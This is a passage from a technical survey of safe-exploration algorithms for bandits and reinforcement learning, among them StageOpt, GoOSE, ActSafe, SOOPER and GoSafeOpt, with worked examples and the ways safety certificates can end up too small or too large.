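and the two together give a = 1 and b = 1. In practice, each observation is noisy and the learner needs many of them. It also has to choose a correction that is safe for every plausible a and b. But the corrections come from obeying the limit, so the learner doesn't have to add disturbances of its own. Schiffer and Janson call this "free exploration".

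It works only if the noise often pushes the state far enough for the limit to matter. The 2024 paper therefore proves √T regret for noise with a sufficiently wide range and T^(2/3) for other noise. In a second part, Schiffer and Janson (2025) extend √T to all the noise distributions they consider. They can do so because the limit either affects the controller often enough to speed up learning or matters so rarely that the learner can treat the problem as nearly unconstrained, where √T was already achievable. No algorithm can do better than √T in general, because a problem with very loose limits is an unconstrained one.

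Their regret is also measured against a stronger competitor, a linear controller that corrects itself whenever it would break the limit. This matters most when the noise is unbounded. The state can then be arbitrarily large, so the only linear controller that always keeps the expected next state within bounds is the one that sets it to zero at every step, however much control that takes.

The √T result covers only one-dimensional states and controls, with limits on the state but not the control. A heater with a maximum output would need a limit on the control as well. The learner must also know the noise distribution and start with enough information about a and b to act safely. Schiffer and Janson expect many of their results to extend to more dimensions, but have not proved it.

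The guarantee also applies to the *expected* next state, so noise can push the actual state outside the bounds. An operator who needs to keep the actual state within them must set tighter limits on the expected state. If the noise is normally distributed and the chance of any violation over a million steps must be at most 1%, those limits must be about 5.7 standard deviations inside the real ones. If the bounds are too narrow to allow that margin, neither a first phase nor continuous learning can meet the requirement.

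### Choosing between the two designs

If the actions that earn reward also provide the information needed for safety, a separate first phase usually adds regret for no benefit. It helps when choosing actions only for reward would leave something important unmeasured, or when people need a fixed result before starting the second phase.

| Situation | Design | Example |
|---|---|---|
| One unknown number determines safety | Interleave, and update the certificate every round | Dose example |
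| The learner can scale actions back towards a safe one and measure their costs | Interleave | ROFUL, S-COLTS |
| Actions are unrelated, and the limit applies to the expected cost of a mixture | Interleave | OPLB |
| The limit is a floor below the baseline's reward | Interleave; early baseline play ends by itself | SEGE, StepMix |
| Noise often pushes a one-dimensional linear system against its limit | Interleave | Schiffer and Janson |
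| The baseline is safe, but its cost is unknown | Short first phase to measure it | OPLB with unknown baseline cost |
| The learner has to infer costs from rewards | Separate first phase | Safe-LUCB |
| The baseline margin is thin, a much safer policy may exist and the run is very long | Separate search for a better baseline | MA-OPS |
| The designers have not yet chosen the reward | Separate first phase | SWEET |
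| A regulator must approve a fixed safe range before use | Separate first phase | Dose example with a fixed certificate |
| Certified actions reveal nothing about better ones, and every action must be safe | Neither; change the starting set, the model or the promise | Only the zero action is known to be safe |

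## Applying the procedure to smooth unknown functions and physical systems

Most of the algorithms so far assume either that cost is a weighted sum or that the system has finitely many states. Many physical systems fit neither description. A room may warm slowly as its fans slow down and then quickly once hot air starts to recirculate, and a robot's position can take any value. The learner can still certify untried actions under the weaker assumption that similar actions have similar costs.

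### Predictions with error bars

A *Gaussian process* is a model that gives a predicted value and an error bar (a standard deviation) at every point, including points with no data. Its *kernel* specifies how strongly the values at two points are correlated. The correlation usually falls with distance, so a measurement narrows the error bars most at the measured point and less further away. One safe measurement can therefore certify neighbouring actions as safe.

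Suppose that before any data the prediction is m everywhere, with standard deviation s. The learner measures y at one point, with noise of standard deviation σ. At a second point, whose value has correlation k with the first, the model then gives

prediction = m + ks²(y − m)/(s² + σ²), variance = s² − k²s⁴/(s² + σ²).

In the cooling room, the engineers might expect 27 °C at every setting, with a standard deviation of 4 degrees and a correlation of exp(−g²/800) between settings g points apart. They know slowing the fans by 20 points is safe, and they measure 24 °C there with noise of 0.5 degrees. The model now predicts 24.2 ± 1.3 °C at 26 points and 25.2 ± 3.2 °C at 40 points. After adding two standard deviations as a precaution, the learner can certify settings up to 26 points. If it then measures 24.6 °C at 26 points, it can certify settings up to 31.

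Two standard deviations are too few for a guarantee that covers every action and every round. Sui and colleagues use

β = B + σ√(2(γ + 1 + log(1/δ)))

standard deviations instead. B limits how irregular the unknown function can be, and the user has to supply it. The *information gain* γ is the most that the measurements so far could have revealed about the function. It has a similar role to the number of dimensions p in the linear formulas, and it grows slowly for very smooth functions.

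### StageOpt

StageOpt combines these error bars with a Lipschitz constant L, which is the fastest rate at which cost can change as the action changes. (Sui and colleagues state the limit as a floor on a safety function.) The algorithm works as follows:

1. Compute an interval for the cost of each action. Keep only the part that agrees with all earlier intervals, so that no interval ever widens.
2. Certify an action if some certified action's highest plausible cost, plus L times the distance between the two, is within the limit.
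3. List the *expanders*. These are the certified actions that could certify something new if their true cost were the lowest plausible one.
4. Measure the expander with the widest interval and return to step 1.
5. End the first phase when every expander's interval is narrower than a tolerance ε.
6. For the remaining rounds, play the certified action with the highest optimistic reward.

If L = 0.2 degrees per point in the cooling room and the interval at 20 points runs from 23.5 to 25 °C, the upper end certifies settings up to 30 points, because (27 − 25)/0.2 = 10. The lower end would certify settings up to 37.5 points, so the 20-point setting is an expander. At full fan speed, even the lower end of an interval from 21.9 to 22.1 °C would certify settings only up to 25.5 points. The learner has already certified those settings, so there is no reason to measure at full speed again.

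With probability at least 1 − δ, every action in the first phase is safe, and the learner finishes expanding after about

8(N + 1)β²γ / (ε² log(1 + 1/σ²))

rounds, where N is the number of actions it could ever certify from its starting set. The guarantee does not extend to a safe region that is separate from the starting one. A second theorem bounds how long the second phase needs to find an action whose reward is within a chosen tolerance of the best in the certified region. Neither theorem bounds regret.

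The bound on the length of the first phase is far too large to use as a schedule. With 200 reachable actions, ε = 0.1 and the noise in the paper's simulations, it gives about 27,000 rounds even before multiplying by the factor β²γ. In the simulations, which had only 100 rounds, the first phase ended when the certified region had not grown for ten rounds, or after 80 rounds at the latest.

In these simulations, StageOpt chose among 625 actions on a square grid. For each type of problem, Sui and colleagues drew 30 combinations of reward and safety functions and started from ten safe points in each. They compared StageOpt with SafeOpt, an earlier algorithm that alternates between expanding the safe set and optimising reward. StageOpt expanded the safe set at least as fast and found high-reward actions sooner, although the two performed similarly in the simplest problem. Because its phases are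 separate, StageOpt also doesn't need to weigh uncertainty about safety against uncertainty about reward, which may be in different units.

The clinical test had one patient, who was paralysed in all four limbs. Over ten weeks and 564 trials, StageOpt chose patterns of electrical stimulation for the spinal cord to help the patient grip. It learned from comparisons between patterns instead of from numerical scores. The physicians were confident that it had reached the whole safe region after 300 to 400 trials, and StageOpt never tried a pattern outside the safety limit. After about 400 trials, its patterns worked better than the physicians' best choice.

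These results are encouraging, but the model assumes that the patient's response to stimulation stays the same. Practice or recovery could account for some of the improvement during the ten weeks of rehabilitation, and a trial with one patient can't separate these effects from better stimulation.

### Starting from a larger safe region

StageOpt can start from a single safe action. *Regret Bounds for Safe Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization* (Amani, Alizadeh and Thrampoulidis, 2020) assumes a larger starting set and uses it to prove a regret bound. Its algorithm, SGP-UCB, plays random actions from this set for n rounds. It then plays the action certified as safe that has the highest optimistic reward, and updates the certified set after every round. It needs neither expanders nor a Lipschitz constant.

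The analysis extends that of Safe-LUCB. Each action now has a list of features that depends on the kernel, and λ measures how much information a random starting action provides about the least explored combination of features. The first phase lasts

n = 8σ²β/(λε²)

rounds, subject to a minimum, where β is the square of the number of standard deviations in the error bars. Regret is at most of order n + √(Tβγ).

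Amani and colleagues measure regret against the best action that is at least ε below the limit, which is why this rate looks better than Safe-LUCB's T^(2/3). The tolerance ε therefore acts as an assumed safety gap. If the true optimum is on the limit and the learner loses reward in proportion to ε in each round, the total loss is of order 1/ε² + εT. Choosing ε = T^(−1/3) minimises this order and gives the T^(2/3) rate again.

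The starting set must also be varied enough to reveal every feature of the cost. A linear cost in p dimensions requires at least p suitable actions, and a quadratic cost in two dimensions requires six. The very smooth functions that engineers often model with a squared-exponential kernel require on the order of (p + log(T/ε))^p. Ignoring constants, this is about 160 for the settings in the paper's simulations, which had only 100 actions in total.

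Amani and colleagues ran 30 simulations of 500 rounds for each size of starting set. SGP-UCB had lower regret than StageOpt when the starting set was large. StageOpt did better with a medium-sized set, and SGP-UCB performed poorly with a small one. A version with no first phase had nearly linear regret because it never expanded the safe set properly. The comparison shows that SGP-UCB needs a good starting set, but it doesn't test the theorem's schedule. For a squared-exponential kernel, the formula for n is doubled, which gives a first phase of at least 73,000 rounds here. The simulations instead ended the first phase when the certified set stopped growing, or after 100 rounds at most.

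### Expanding only towards the goal

StageOpt tries to certify everything it can reach, including areas unlikely to contain a good action. If slowing the fans beyond 30 points saved no more energy, the learner would still use trials to find out whether 45 points was safe. *Safe Exploration for Interactive Machine Learning* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2019) argues that this wastes measurements, and *Transductive Active Learning* (2024) likewise describes SafeOpt's expansion as undirected.

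Turchetta and colleagues propose GoOSE (Goal Oriented Safe Exploration), which adds a safety check to any ordinary optimisation algorithm. The optimiser proposes an action from the optimistic set, which contains every action that could still prove safe. If the action is already certified as safe, the learner takes it. Otherwise, GoOSE looks for uncertified actions that could help show that the proposed action is safe, then measures a certified action whose result could certify one of them. It repeats this until it either certifies the proposed action or rules it out, in which case the optimiser proposes another.

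A user-supplied score determines which uncertified actions GoOSE tries to certify first. A bad score can waste measurements, but it can't make GoOSE take an unsafe action. The worst-case number of safety measurements is of the same order as for full expansion, whatever the score. If the score is the same for every action, GoOSE behaves like an earlier undirected method.

In simulations with one-dimensional and two-dimensional actions, GoOSE had lower average regret than SafeOpt and StageOpt. The advantage was larger in two dimensions, where the boundary of the safe set contains more points. But these tests used the same function for reward and safety, so the safest action was also the best and the actions near the boundary were the worst, which favours a method that avoids the boundary. In the original cooling-room example, the best setting is on the limit, so goal-directed expansion would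 help less.

GoOSE also works for a robot that must travel between states. Here a state counts as safe only if the robot can both reach it and get back without crossing unsafe ground. Turchetta and colleagues simulated a Mars rover on real elevation maps from 16 sites. The rover could climb slopes of 30°, and they set the limit at 25°. They compared GoOSE with SEO, an algorithm that plans for reward but cannot guarantee finding a path. The table gives each algorithm's results as a percentage of those of an undirected method:

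| | GoOSE | SEO |
|---|---|---|
| Measurements before finding a path | 30.0% | 38.4% |
| Travel cost of exploration | 12.7% | 0.7% |
| Computing time per step | 37.8% | 518% |

GoOSE needed the fewest measurements, but the rover travelled far less with SEO. If the rover's battery power is limited, an operator might prefer SEO, or change GoOSE's score to favour nearby states.

The rover simulation assumes that each move has only one possible outcome. *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (2026) extends the approach to environments where outcomes are random. The method adds a state to its certified set only after checking that the robot can reach it safely from the existing set and return to that set.

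### Learning how a system moves

A controller with thousands of parameters is too complex for StageOpt, which treats each controller as a single point. *ACTSAFE* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) notes that safe optimisation has worked well on physical systems, but mainly for simple controllers with a few parameters. Its algorithm, ActSafe, learns a model of the system's *dynamics*, meaning how the next state depends on the current state and action. It can then predict the cost of policies it has never run.

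In the first phase, which lasts a fixed number of episodes, ActSafe explores without using reward. In each episode, it runs the certified policy predicted to visit the states and actions where the model's predictions are most uncertain, then updates the model. In the second phase, it maximises reward among the certified policies. The proof assumes smooth dynamics with a known bound on their irregularity, Gaussian noise, and at least one safe policy to start from. Under these assumptions, with probability at least 1 − δ, every episode of the first phase keeps expected cost within the limit, and after enough episodes ActSafe can find a nearly optimal policy within the region it can reach.

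The theoretical version certifies a new policy by comparing it with one it has already certified. The old policy's worst-case cost, plus a penalty for the difference between the two policies' actions, must be within the limit. The penalty is severe because a small change in one action can alter the rest of the episode. For example, suppose an episode has 100 steps with a cost of at most 1 per step, the noise is 0.1, and the smoothness constants for cost and dynamics are both 1. If the old policy's worst-case cost is 10 below the limit, the new policy's actions can differ from the old one's by only about 0.0001 per step. The bound on the length of the first phase also grows with the sixth power of the episode length, so doubling the episode length multiplies the bound by at least 64.

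The practical version drops this comparison. It certifies any policy whose cost is within the limit under every current model, so certified policies are safe if the true system is among those models. Using Gaussian processes, As and colleagues tested it on two simulated tasks, a pendulum and a pole balanced on a cart. ActSafe incurred no safety costs over ten exploratory episodes on each task. A version that relied on the average prediction broke the limit, though it later earned slightly more reward.

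### Falling back on a cautious policy

Wendl and colleagues object that a separate expansion phase makes the learner spend effort on a policy unrelated to its task. They also object that the guarantee covers only the final policy, so performance during exploration can be arbitrarily poor. Their algorithm, SOOPER, pursues reward from the first episode and keeps a cautious policy available as the baseline.

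Before each action, SOOPER adds the cost so far in the episode to a pessimistic estimate of what would follow if it took that action and then handed over to the baseline. If the total is below the limit, it takes the action. Otherwise, the baseline acts. For example, let the limit be 25 and the cost so far 10. If the pessimistic estimate for the next action is 12, the learner can proceed. A few steps later, with a cost so far of 14 and an estimate of 12, the baseline has to take over. (The actual rule gives later costs less weight.)

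SOOPER trains its main policy inside the learned model, where mistakes do no harm. A simulated episode ends when the baseline would take over, and the policy receives a pessimistic estimate of the reward the baseline would earn from there. The policy therefore learns to avoid triggering the baseline whenever it can safely do better. A bonus for visiting uncertain states makes it explore, so the certified set grows while the policy learns its task.

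The safety theorem makes smoothness and noise assumptions similar to ActSafe's. It also assumes that, from every state, the baseline would incur no more cost than the best policy. This is much stronger than requiring the baseline to be safe from the usual starting point, because the main policy may hand over control in a state that the baseline would never have entered by itself.

The regret bound is of order Γ^(7/2)√T, where T is the number of episodes and Γ is the information gain about the dynamics. For very smooth dynamics, Γ grows only as a power of log T, and regret is sublinear. For rougher dynamics, Γ can grow faster than T^(1/7), and the bound then guarantees nothing because it grows faster than T. The proof requires the best policy to be strictly below the limit, though it can be arbitrarily close.

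Wendl and colleagues tested SOOPER on five simulated tasks in which the true dynamics differed from those used to train the baseline. SOOPER stayed within the cost limit on all five, and matched or beat the reward of every other method that did so. It also kept its average cost within the limit when they added random disturbances of up to 0.25 to actions that ranged from −1 to 1. When they removed the early endings from the simulated episodes, the policy kept incurring high costs in two tasks, because its training no longer included any signal of when the baseline would step in.

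The hardware test used a remote-controlled race car that had to reach a goal behind three tyres, with a controller acting 60 times a second. The baseline came from a simulator. After training on the real car, SOOPER earned about twice the baseline's reward, and its average cost over five repetitions stayed within the limit throughout. In a second test, the baseline was trained on 25,000 recorded steps, about ten minutes of real driving, and the results were similar. The limit applies to expected cost, so the car may have touched a tyre in either test.

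### Starting without a fallback controller

A system can sometimes do without a safe baseline if its current state is known to be far enough from unsafe ones. *Learning Safe Control via On-the-Fly Bandit Exploration* (Capone, Cosner et al., 2025) studies a system that starts well inside a known set of safe states and has a known maximum speed, so there is some time to experiment before it can reach the edge of that set.

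The method uses a *control barrier function*, a known function of the state that is positive inside the safe set and falls to zero at its edge. The controller normally follows the user's commands, but changes them if it can't certify that the barrier function will fall slowly enough. When uncertainty is so high that no command passes this test, the controller tries the one with the best effect under an optimistic estimate, measures the result and updates its model.

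Capone and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the controller finds a certifiable command before the system reaches the point of no return. This may take up to N measurements, so they must be frequent. If the system is half a metre from that point, moves at up to 2 metres a second and needs 50 measurements, the measurements must be less than 5 milliseconds apart. The theorem's condition on this interval is printed the wrong way round, but the explanation calls for frequent measurements. The proof also assumes that a suitable command always exists, with some margin. The tests were simulations of cruise control and a small drone.

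### What survives with neural networks

Gaussian processes become slow with large datasets and struggle with inputs such as camera images. In these cases, ActSafe and SOOPER train several neural networks on the same data and use their disagreement as the error bar. The decision rules stay the same, and SOOPER's hand-over remains safe if the true dynamics are inside the error bars and the baseline meets its assumptions. However, there is no longer a proof that the error bars are wide enough, and if they are too narrow, the certified set can be too large. The regret and sample bounds no longer apply either, because they depend on how a Gaussian process's uncertainty shrinks.

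A network with random initial weights can't certify anything useful either, so As and colleagues gave ActSafe, and the methods they compared it with, 200,000 warm-up steps in which unsafe actions carried no penalty. The warm-up made up less than 5% of all the data. On simulated navigation tasks with camera images, ActSafe then broke the limit far less than the other methods, though one of them earned slightly more reward. On three harder tasks, where reward came only at the goal, ActSafe broke the limit once. An operator would need a simulator or a supervised test site for the warm-up.

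SOOPER avoids such a warm-up on the real system by starting from a trained baseline, but training that baseline still requires data or a simulator. In one simulated task, a larger penalty for uncertainty kept SOOPER within the limit more reliably, with little loss of reward. In practice, the size of this penalty needs testing before use, because the value the theorem gives depends on constants that nobody knows for a neural network.

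### Learning to explore before the task is known

SWEET showed that a safe first phase can prepare a learner for any later reward. Yang, Simão and colleagues (2023) pursue the same aim with neural networks in *Reinforcement Learning by Guided Safe Exploration*, but move the first phase to a laboratory or simulator where violations do no harm. There they train a *safe guide*, a policy that explores as widely as it can within the cost limit. The guide receives no information about the later task and is rewarded only for moving further at each step, with an incentive to vary its actions.

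Once the task is known, a second policy, the student, learns to perform it in the real environment. The student starts each episode, but the guide takes over for the rest of it once the student incurs a cost. The student also earns a bonus for acting like the guide, which grows when the student is unsafe and shrinks as the student improves.

SOOPER switches to the safe policy when it predicts a violation, whereas the safe-guide method switches only after some cost has occurred. Switching that late is acceptable only if the limit allows a few unsafe steps per episode. Yang and colleagues prove that the guide remains safe in the new environment if the safety-related dynamics are the same and the new limit is no tighter. They do not prove this for the student or for the two policies together.

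The experiments covered three simulated navigation tasks, with ten runs each. Only two methods stayed within the limit throughout training: the safe guide with this hand-over rule, and a method whose expert had already trained on the target task. Gradually reducing the guide's share of the actions, regardless of what the student did, was not reliably safe. Continuing to train a pretrained policy also failed, because the policy had trouble adapting to the new reward. The comparison leaves out the training needed to produce the guide, though an operator could reuse the guide for several later tasks.

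### An early industrial case

The 2018 data-centre trial by Lazic and colleagues followed the same basic sequence, but used operating records instead of a computed certificate and a linear model instead of a Gaussian process. The linear model was enough because the team needed good predictions only near normal operation. The neural-network version of ActSafe can handle much more complicated systems, but it needs so much more data that its warm-up alone would take 139 days at one action a minute.

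## When the certified set is too small

A certified set much smaller than the safe set causes no violations, so nothing alerts the operator that the system is earning less reward than it could, possibly for the whole run. A small shortfall is normal, since even the best-timed first phase leaves the certified set slightly too small when the optimum lies on the safety limit. The failures below are larger, and more rounds of the same kind do little to fix them.

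### Ending the first phase too early

In the two-dimensional simulation by Amani and colleagues, skipping the first phase led to much higher regret, even though the learner kept updating its certified set. Each action x was a pair of numbers between −1 and 1, and the learner minimised a loss with true weights μ = (0.9, 0.044) over 100,000 rounds. An action was safe if μ·Bx ≤ 0.9, where the matrix B had rows (0.6, 1.8) and (1.8, 0.4). The noise scale was 0.1, δ was 0.01 and the regularisation constant r was 1.

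The best action is the corner (−1, −1), with a loss of −0.944. Its cost is −2.26, so its safety gap is 3.16, and even a crude estimate should be enough to certify it. After a first phase of 1,054 rounds, the certified set included this corner. Without a first phase, the corner was still uncertified after 50,000 rounds.

The settings suggest how the learner got stuck. B stretches actions by a factor of 2.3 along the direction (0.73, 0.69), but by only 1.3 along (0.69, −0.73). Less stretching means less uncertainty about cost, so the longest actions the learner can initially certify lie along (0.69, −0.73). Optimism about the loss makes long actions look better, so the learner plays these and learns nothing about the other direction. With the usual confidence ellipsoid, it would settle near (−0.81, 0.86), which has a loss of −0.69, and add about 0.25 to its regret in every later round.

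The best corner lies almost exactly along the neglected direction. By the end of the run, the learner could say only that the corner's cost was between about −4.9 and 4.8. This range even widens slowly, because β grows with the number of rounds. (The simulation replaced the ellipsoid with the simpler shape that has 2p corners, so its learner may have followed a somewhat different path.)

The sign of this failure is that uncertainty along some direction stops falling while the learner still has safe actions that would explore it. Deliberately choosing those actions can fix the problem quickly. Here, playing the longest initially safe action along (0.73, 0.69) about 15 times would certify the best corner, provided the noise averages out. The planned first phase was much longer, mainly because its formula has a minimum that guards against unlucky random draws. SEGE's rule would also prevent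 the problem by forcing exploration whenever the least explored direction falls behind.

### A safe region in separate pieces

Suppose a robot arm is safe with gentle control settings and with stiff ones, but oscillates dangerously with settings in between. StageOpt and SafeOpt certify each new setting from its neighbours, so a learner that starts with gentle settings can never certify the stiff ones, even with a longer first phase.

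Baumann, Marco and colleagues (2021), in *GoSafe*, cross the gap by watching each experiment as it runs and stepping in before anything goes wrong. Sukhija, Turchetta and colleagues (2022), in *GoSafeOpt*, give a version that works for more complex systems:

1. Run certified controllers and record every state they pass through. If a controller kept the arm at least 10 cm from a wall for a whole run, it would also do so from any state it reached during that run.
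2. When the current piece of the safe region is fully explored, try an uncertified controller.
3. At each measurement, look for a recorded state whose safety margin is at least L × (its distance from the current state + the furthest the system can move before the next measurement). L bounds how fast the margin can change with the state.
4. If there is no such state, hand over to the recorded controller with the most margin left. If the trial ends without a hand-over, the new controller is safe, and the learner can expand the certified set around it.

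For example, suppose L = 1, the recorded margin is 10 cm and the arm moves at most 1 cm between measurements. The trial can continue while the arm is within 9 cm of the recorded state. If the arm is 9.5 cm away at the next measurement, the recorded controller takes over with at least 0.5 cm of margin left.

A controller may be safe even if its trial was interrupted. GoSafeOpt therefore keeps a list of interruptions and allows another trial of that controller once newly recorded states cover the point of interruption.

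Besides a safe starting controller, this method requires the learner to measure the state often and know how far the state can move between measurements. The safety limit must also apply to the worst moment of a run, such as the closest approach to a wall. If it applied to a total added up over the run, a backup could start too late, after most of the allowance was gone. The method can also miss the best controller, even if that controller is safe. If it briefly takes the arm through states for which the learner has no backup, every trial of it ends early.

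Baumann and colleagues tested GoSafe on a real pendulum, a pole balanced on a rotating arm. After 20 SafeOpt experiments in the starting region and 100 more to learn where backups would work, GoSafe found a second safe region with a slightly better controller. The pole never fell. In two runs, a method that discouraged risky settings without forbidding them found similar controllers after only 28 and 18 experiments, but the pole fell 10 and 7 times.

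The original GoSafe explores different starting states, which becomes impractical with more than about three state variables. GoSafeOpt avoids this by recording only the states it happens to visit. Sukhija and colleagues tested it on a simulated robot arm with six state variables and two control parameters, in 20 runs of 200 experiments each. GoSafeOpt came within 0.007 of the best reward found by a grid search, while SafeOpt barely improved on its starting controller. On average, 99.9% of GoSafeOpt's experiments were safe, compared with 100% for SafeOpt. The failures occurred during ordinary expansion, not during trials of uncertified controllers.

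GoSafeOpt also beat a version of SafeOpt on a real robot arm working near a wall, and it had no violations in three runs of 50 experiments. This result is weaker evidence about separate regions, because the researchers could not show that the arm's safe region had more than one piece. GoSafeOpt may have reached a better part of the same region sooner.

If expansion has finished but promising actions remain uncertified, they may lie in a separate piece of the safe set. GoSafeOpt treats expansion as finished when the certified set has stopped growing and the learner has measured every action that might enlarge it, or might be optimal, to within a chosen tolerance. Evidence that another safe piece exists has to come from a simulator, similar equipment elsewhere or a monitored trial, because data from inside the certified set can't show it. If engineers already know a safe setting in the other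 piece, they can add it to the starting set, and the learner can expand from both pieces.

### Actions that cannot be scaled back

The set of available actions can also have gaps. Roknilamouki, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Efficient RL for Linear MDPs under Instantaneous Safety Constraints*, describe a car joining a main road as another car approaches. The joining car can wait or accelerate hard enough to merge first, but an intermediate speed would cause a collision. The learner knows about this gap but has to learn how fast it can accelerate without leaving its lane.

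ROFUL and Safe-LUCB's regret proof both rely on scaling an uncertain action back towards a safe one, which can fail when the actions in between are unavailable. Suppose the available actions are the numbers from 0 to 1/3 and from 2/3 to 1, the reward equals the action, and the highest safe action is 0.7. A learner that can certify actions up to 0.67 loses 0.03 per round. If it can certify them only up to 0.66, it has to drop to 1/3 and loses about 0.37 per round.

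In a multi-step problem, these jumps also disrupt the learner's estimates of future reward. A tiny change in the estimated cost weights can remove the better group of actions in some states and suddenly lower the value of reaching them. The usual proofs rely on a short list of value functions that approximates every one the learner might compute. Roknilamouki and colleagues show that with a gap like this one, the list may have to contain at least as many entries as there are states. When every action can be scaled back, the list stays short enough for the proofs to work. Even in that case, they had to correct an earlier proof that overlooked that the certified set changes with the data.

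Their algorithm, NCS-LSVI, starts with a first phase of random actions close to a known safe action in each state. In Safe-LUCB, the first phase has to bring the best action into the certified set. Here it has to make the set stable enough that small changes in the estimates no longer cause large jumps. The guarantee allows gaps in most places, with two conditions:

- every action within a distance ε of the known safe action must be available
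- any action whose cost is within ι of the limit must be available in scaled-back versions, down to a cost of ι below the limit.

In the numerical example, the action 0.7 can be scaled back by just under 5% before it reaches the gap, so ι could be at most 5% of the limit. An isolated action exactly on the limit has no scaled-back version, so the guarantee doesn't cover it.

The first phase's length is of order 1/(ε²ι²), up to logarithmic factors, so halving ι roughly quadruples it. After that, regret grows as √T. In the slides for a talk on this work, Roknilamouki and colleagues leave open whether any algorithm could avoid the 1/(ε²ι²) term.

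The simulations of the merging car used first phases of 1, 300 and 2,000 episodes. The car stayed in its lane in all three cases, and its regret levelled off with the longest first phase. Without the other car, and therefore without the gap in the actions, the learner needed no first phase. These results support the explanation, but they do not test the theorem's schedule, which would require a first phase of more than 19,000 episodes with these settings. The appendix gives the total as 1,000 episodes, which is impossible with a first phase of 2,000.

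A large jump in the chosen action after a small change in the estimates is the sign of this problem. If the better action is strictly below the limit, the learner can certify it by measuring until the uncertainty is smaller than the action's distance from the limit. If the action is exactly on the limit, no finite amount of data will certify it. Engineers may then be able to add settings just below the limit, or allow random mixtures if the limit applies only to expected cost.

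### Error bars wider than necessary

The error bars can also be far wider than the true errors. This makes the first phase much longer, since its length grows with β². Overly wide error bars may also partly explain why OptPess-LP stays on the baseline for so long.

An operator can check whether the error bars are too wide by comparing predicted costs with the averages of repeated measurements at safe actions. Valid error bars may need to be about five standard errors wide to cover a million checks, so only much wider bars are clearly excessive.

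Safe-LUCB's simulation had such error bars. With M set to 0.9, the true length of the weight vector, the formula for β gives 1.48, of which 0.58 is for noise and 0.90 is for the bias from regularisation. Switching to the shape with 2p corners multiplies this by √2, to about 2.1. In well-explored directions, the error bars therefore extend about 21 standard errors on each side.

A smaller r can reduce this width without weakening the guarantee. Lowering r from 1 to 0.01 reduces β from 1.48 to about 0.74, which would cut the number of rounds needed to certify a given action to about a quarter. The learner has to choose r in advance, and a small r is suitable only if the first phase will cover every direction, because it further increases the uncertainty in unexplored directions.

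Accepting a higher probability of error, δ, helps much less. Sukhija and colleagues note that a larger δ makes more actions available and speeds up learning, but also leads to more unsafe trials. But in Safe-LUCB's simulation, raising δ from 0.01 to 0.1 would shrink the noise part of β by only 7%.

Many experiments use narrower error bars than the theory requires. GoSafe's pendulum tests fixed β at 3, which in that paper's formula means about 1.7 standard deviations. Sukhija and colleagues used a simulator to find a suitable range for β and their other settings, then fine-tuned the other settings in controlled experiments on the real arm. Narrower error bars can make learning practical, but the safety theorem does not apply if β is smaller than the theorem requires.

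### Finding the cause

Regret that keeps growing linearly is the clearest sign that the certified set is too small, but an operator can't measure regret without knowing the best safe policy. The operator can instead track the difference between the reward earned and the highest optimistic reward among all actions that might still be safe. If the error bars are valid, this difference is at least as large as the regret per round. When regret grows as √T, the average regret per round should roughly halve each time the number of rounds quadruples. If the difference hardly changes over that many rounds, the learner may be stuck.

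Another sign is that the learner keeps choosing actions at the edge of the certified set. This also happens when the optimum lies on the true safety limit, so the operator has to check whether the edge matches that limit.

Suppose the certified set in the cooling room stops at 40 points because the temperature at that setting could be as high as 27 °C. The operator takes 25 independent readings there, each with noise of 0.5 degrees, and they average 26 °C. The standard error is 0.1 degrees, so the room has about a degree to spare and the certificate is too tight. Even with error bars of five standard errors, these readings should extend the certified set to about 44 points. If the set does not grow, either the learner has stopped updating its certificate or its error bars are too wide. An average close to 27 °C would instead show that 40 points is the real limit.

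This test covers only the part of the boundary where the learner operates. The stuck Safe-LUCB learner would pass it, because (−0.81, 0.86) has a cost of exactly 0.9. The best action was far below the limit in another direction. The operator should therefore also look for uncertified actions that might be safe and whose optimistic reward is higher than the reward the learner now earns. If there are none, and the error bars are valid, the learner has already found the best safe action. If there are some, the uncertainty about their costs helps to identify the problem:

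- If it is still falling, the learner needs more time.
- If it has stopped falling but safe actions could reduce it, the learner stopped exploring too early and should try those actions.
- If it has stopped falling and the learner has already measured every useful safe action precisely, the better actions may be in a separate piece of the safe region.

If the smoothness constant is overstated, expansion stops at a gap that does not exist. This looks the same as when part of the safe set really is separate and expansion can't reach it. More data from the certified set won't distinguish the two cases, but a simulator or a monitored trial with a backup controller can.

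## When the certified set is too large

If the certified set extends past the true limit, the second phase is likely to use the unsafe part. Suppose an unlucky estimate leads the clinic in the dose example to certify doses up to 1.01, when the highest safe dose is 1. Because the benefit rises with the dose, the clinic then gives 1.01 to every remaining patient. If it chose doses at random from the certified range, only about 1% of those patients would get an unsafe dose.

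The same thing happens whenever the limit rules out better actions. Reward then increases towards the boundary of the certified set, where a tiny error can cause a violation, though the same error would do no harm at a dose of 0.5. With several settings to adjust, the estimated boundary is too far out in some places and too close in at others, and the places where it is too far out tend to offer more reward. Optimisation therefore favours actions whose costs the learner has underestimated, which statisticians call the winner's curse.

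### Understated noise

The clinic calculates its allowance of two standard errors from an assumed noise level of 0.5. If the true noise is twice as large, the allowance covers only one standard error, and the chance of certifying an unsafe dose rises from 2.3% to 16%. A longer first phase doesn't reduce this chance, because the allowance shrinks as fast as the error, but it does reduce how far a falsely certified dose exceeds the limit. After 15,900 measurements, such a dose is on average about 0.8% too high. This may matter little to each of the 984,000 patients who receive it if harm increases gradually with the dose. But when the limit is a temperature at which servers shut down, a small excess can do as much damage as a large one.

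Measuring the noise at the baseline may not be enough, because noise can grow with the action. Tokmak, Schön and Baumann (2025), in *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming*, simulated noise that was proportional to the size of the action and produced large errors more often than a normal distribution would. In the run they show, SafeOpt's usual error bars led to violations. But those error bars assumed a noise scale of 0.00001, while an action of 0.1 had a noise scale of 0.02, 2,000 times as large. The result is therefore better evidence about the effect of badly underestimating the noise than about the effect of unusual noise distributions.

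The new algorithm draws random values from a model of the noise and uses the largest as that round's noise bound. With one unknown function and the paper's settings, it needs 71 draws in the first round and 171 in the 200th. It had no violations in the same test or in 200 experiments on a simulated robot arm. However, a wrong noise model would bring back the original problem. The theorem states that the whole run is safe with 90% probability, but the proof bounds the chance of underestimating the noise only for each round separately.

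### A wrong smoothness or norm bound

Gaussian-process methods also need the bound B on how irregular the unknown function can be. B is an upper limit on the function's *norm* in a reproducing kernel Hilbert space, a family of functions that the kernel defines. A function with a larger norm can vary more between measured points, so its error bars have to be wider.

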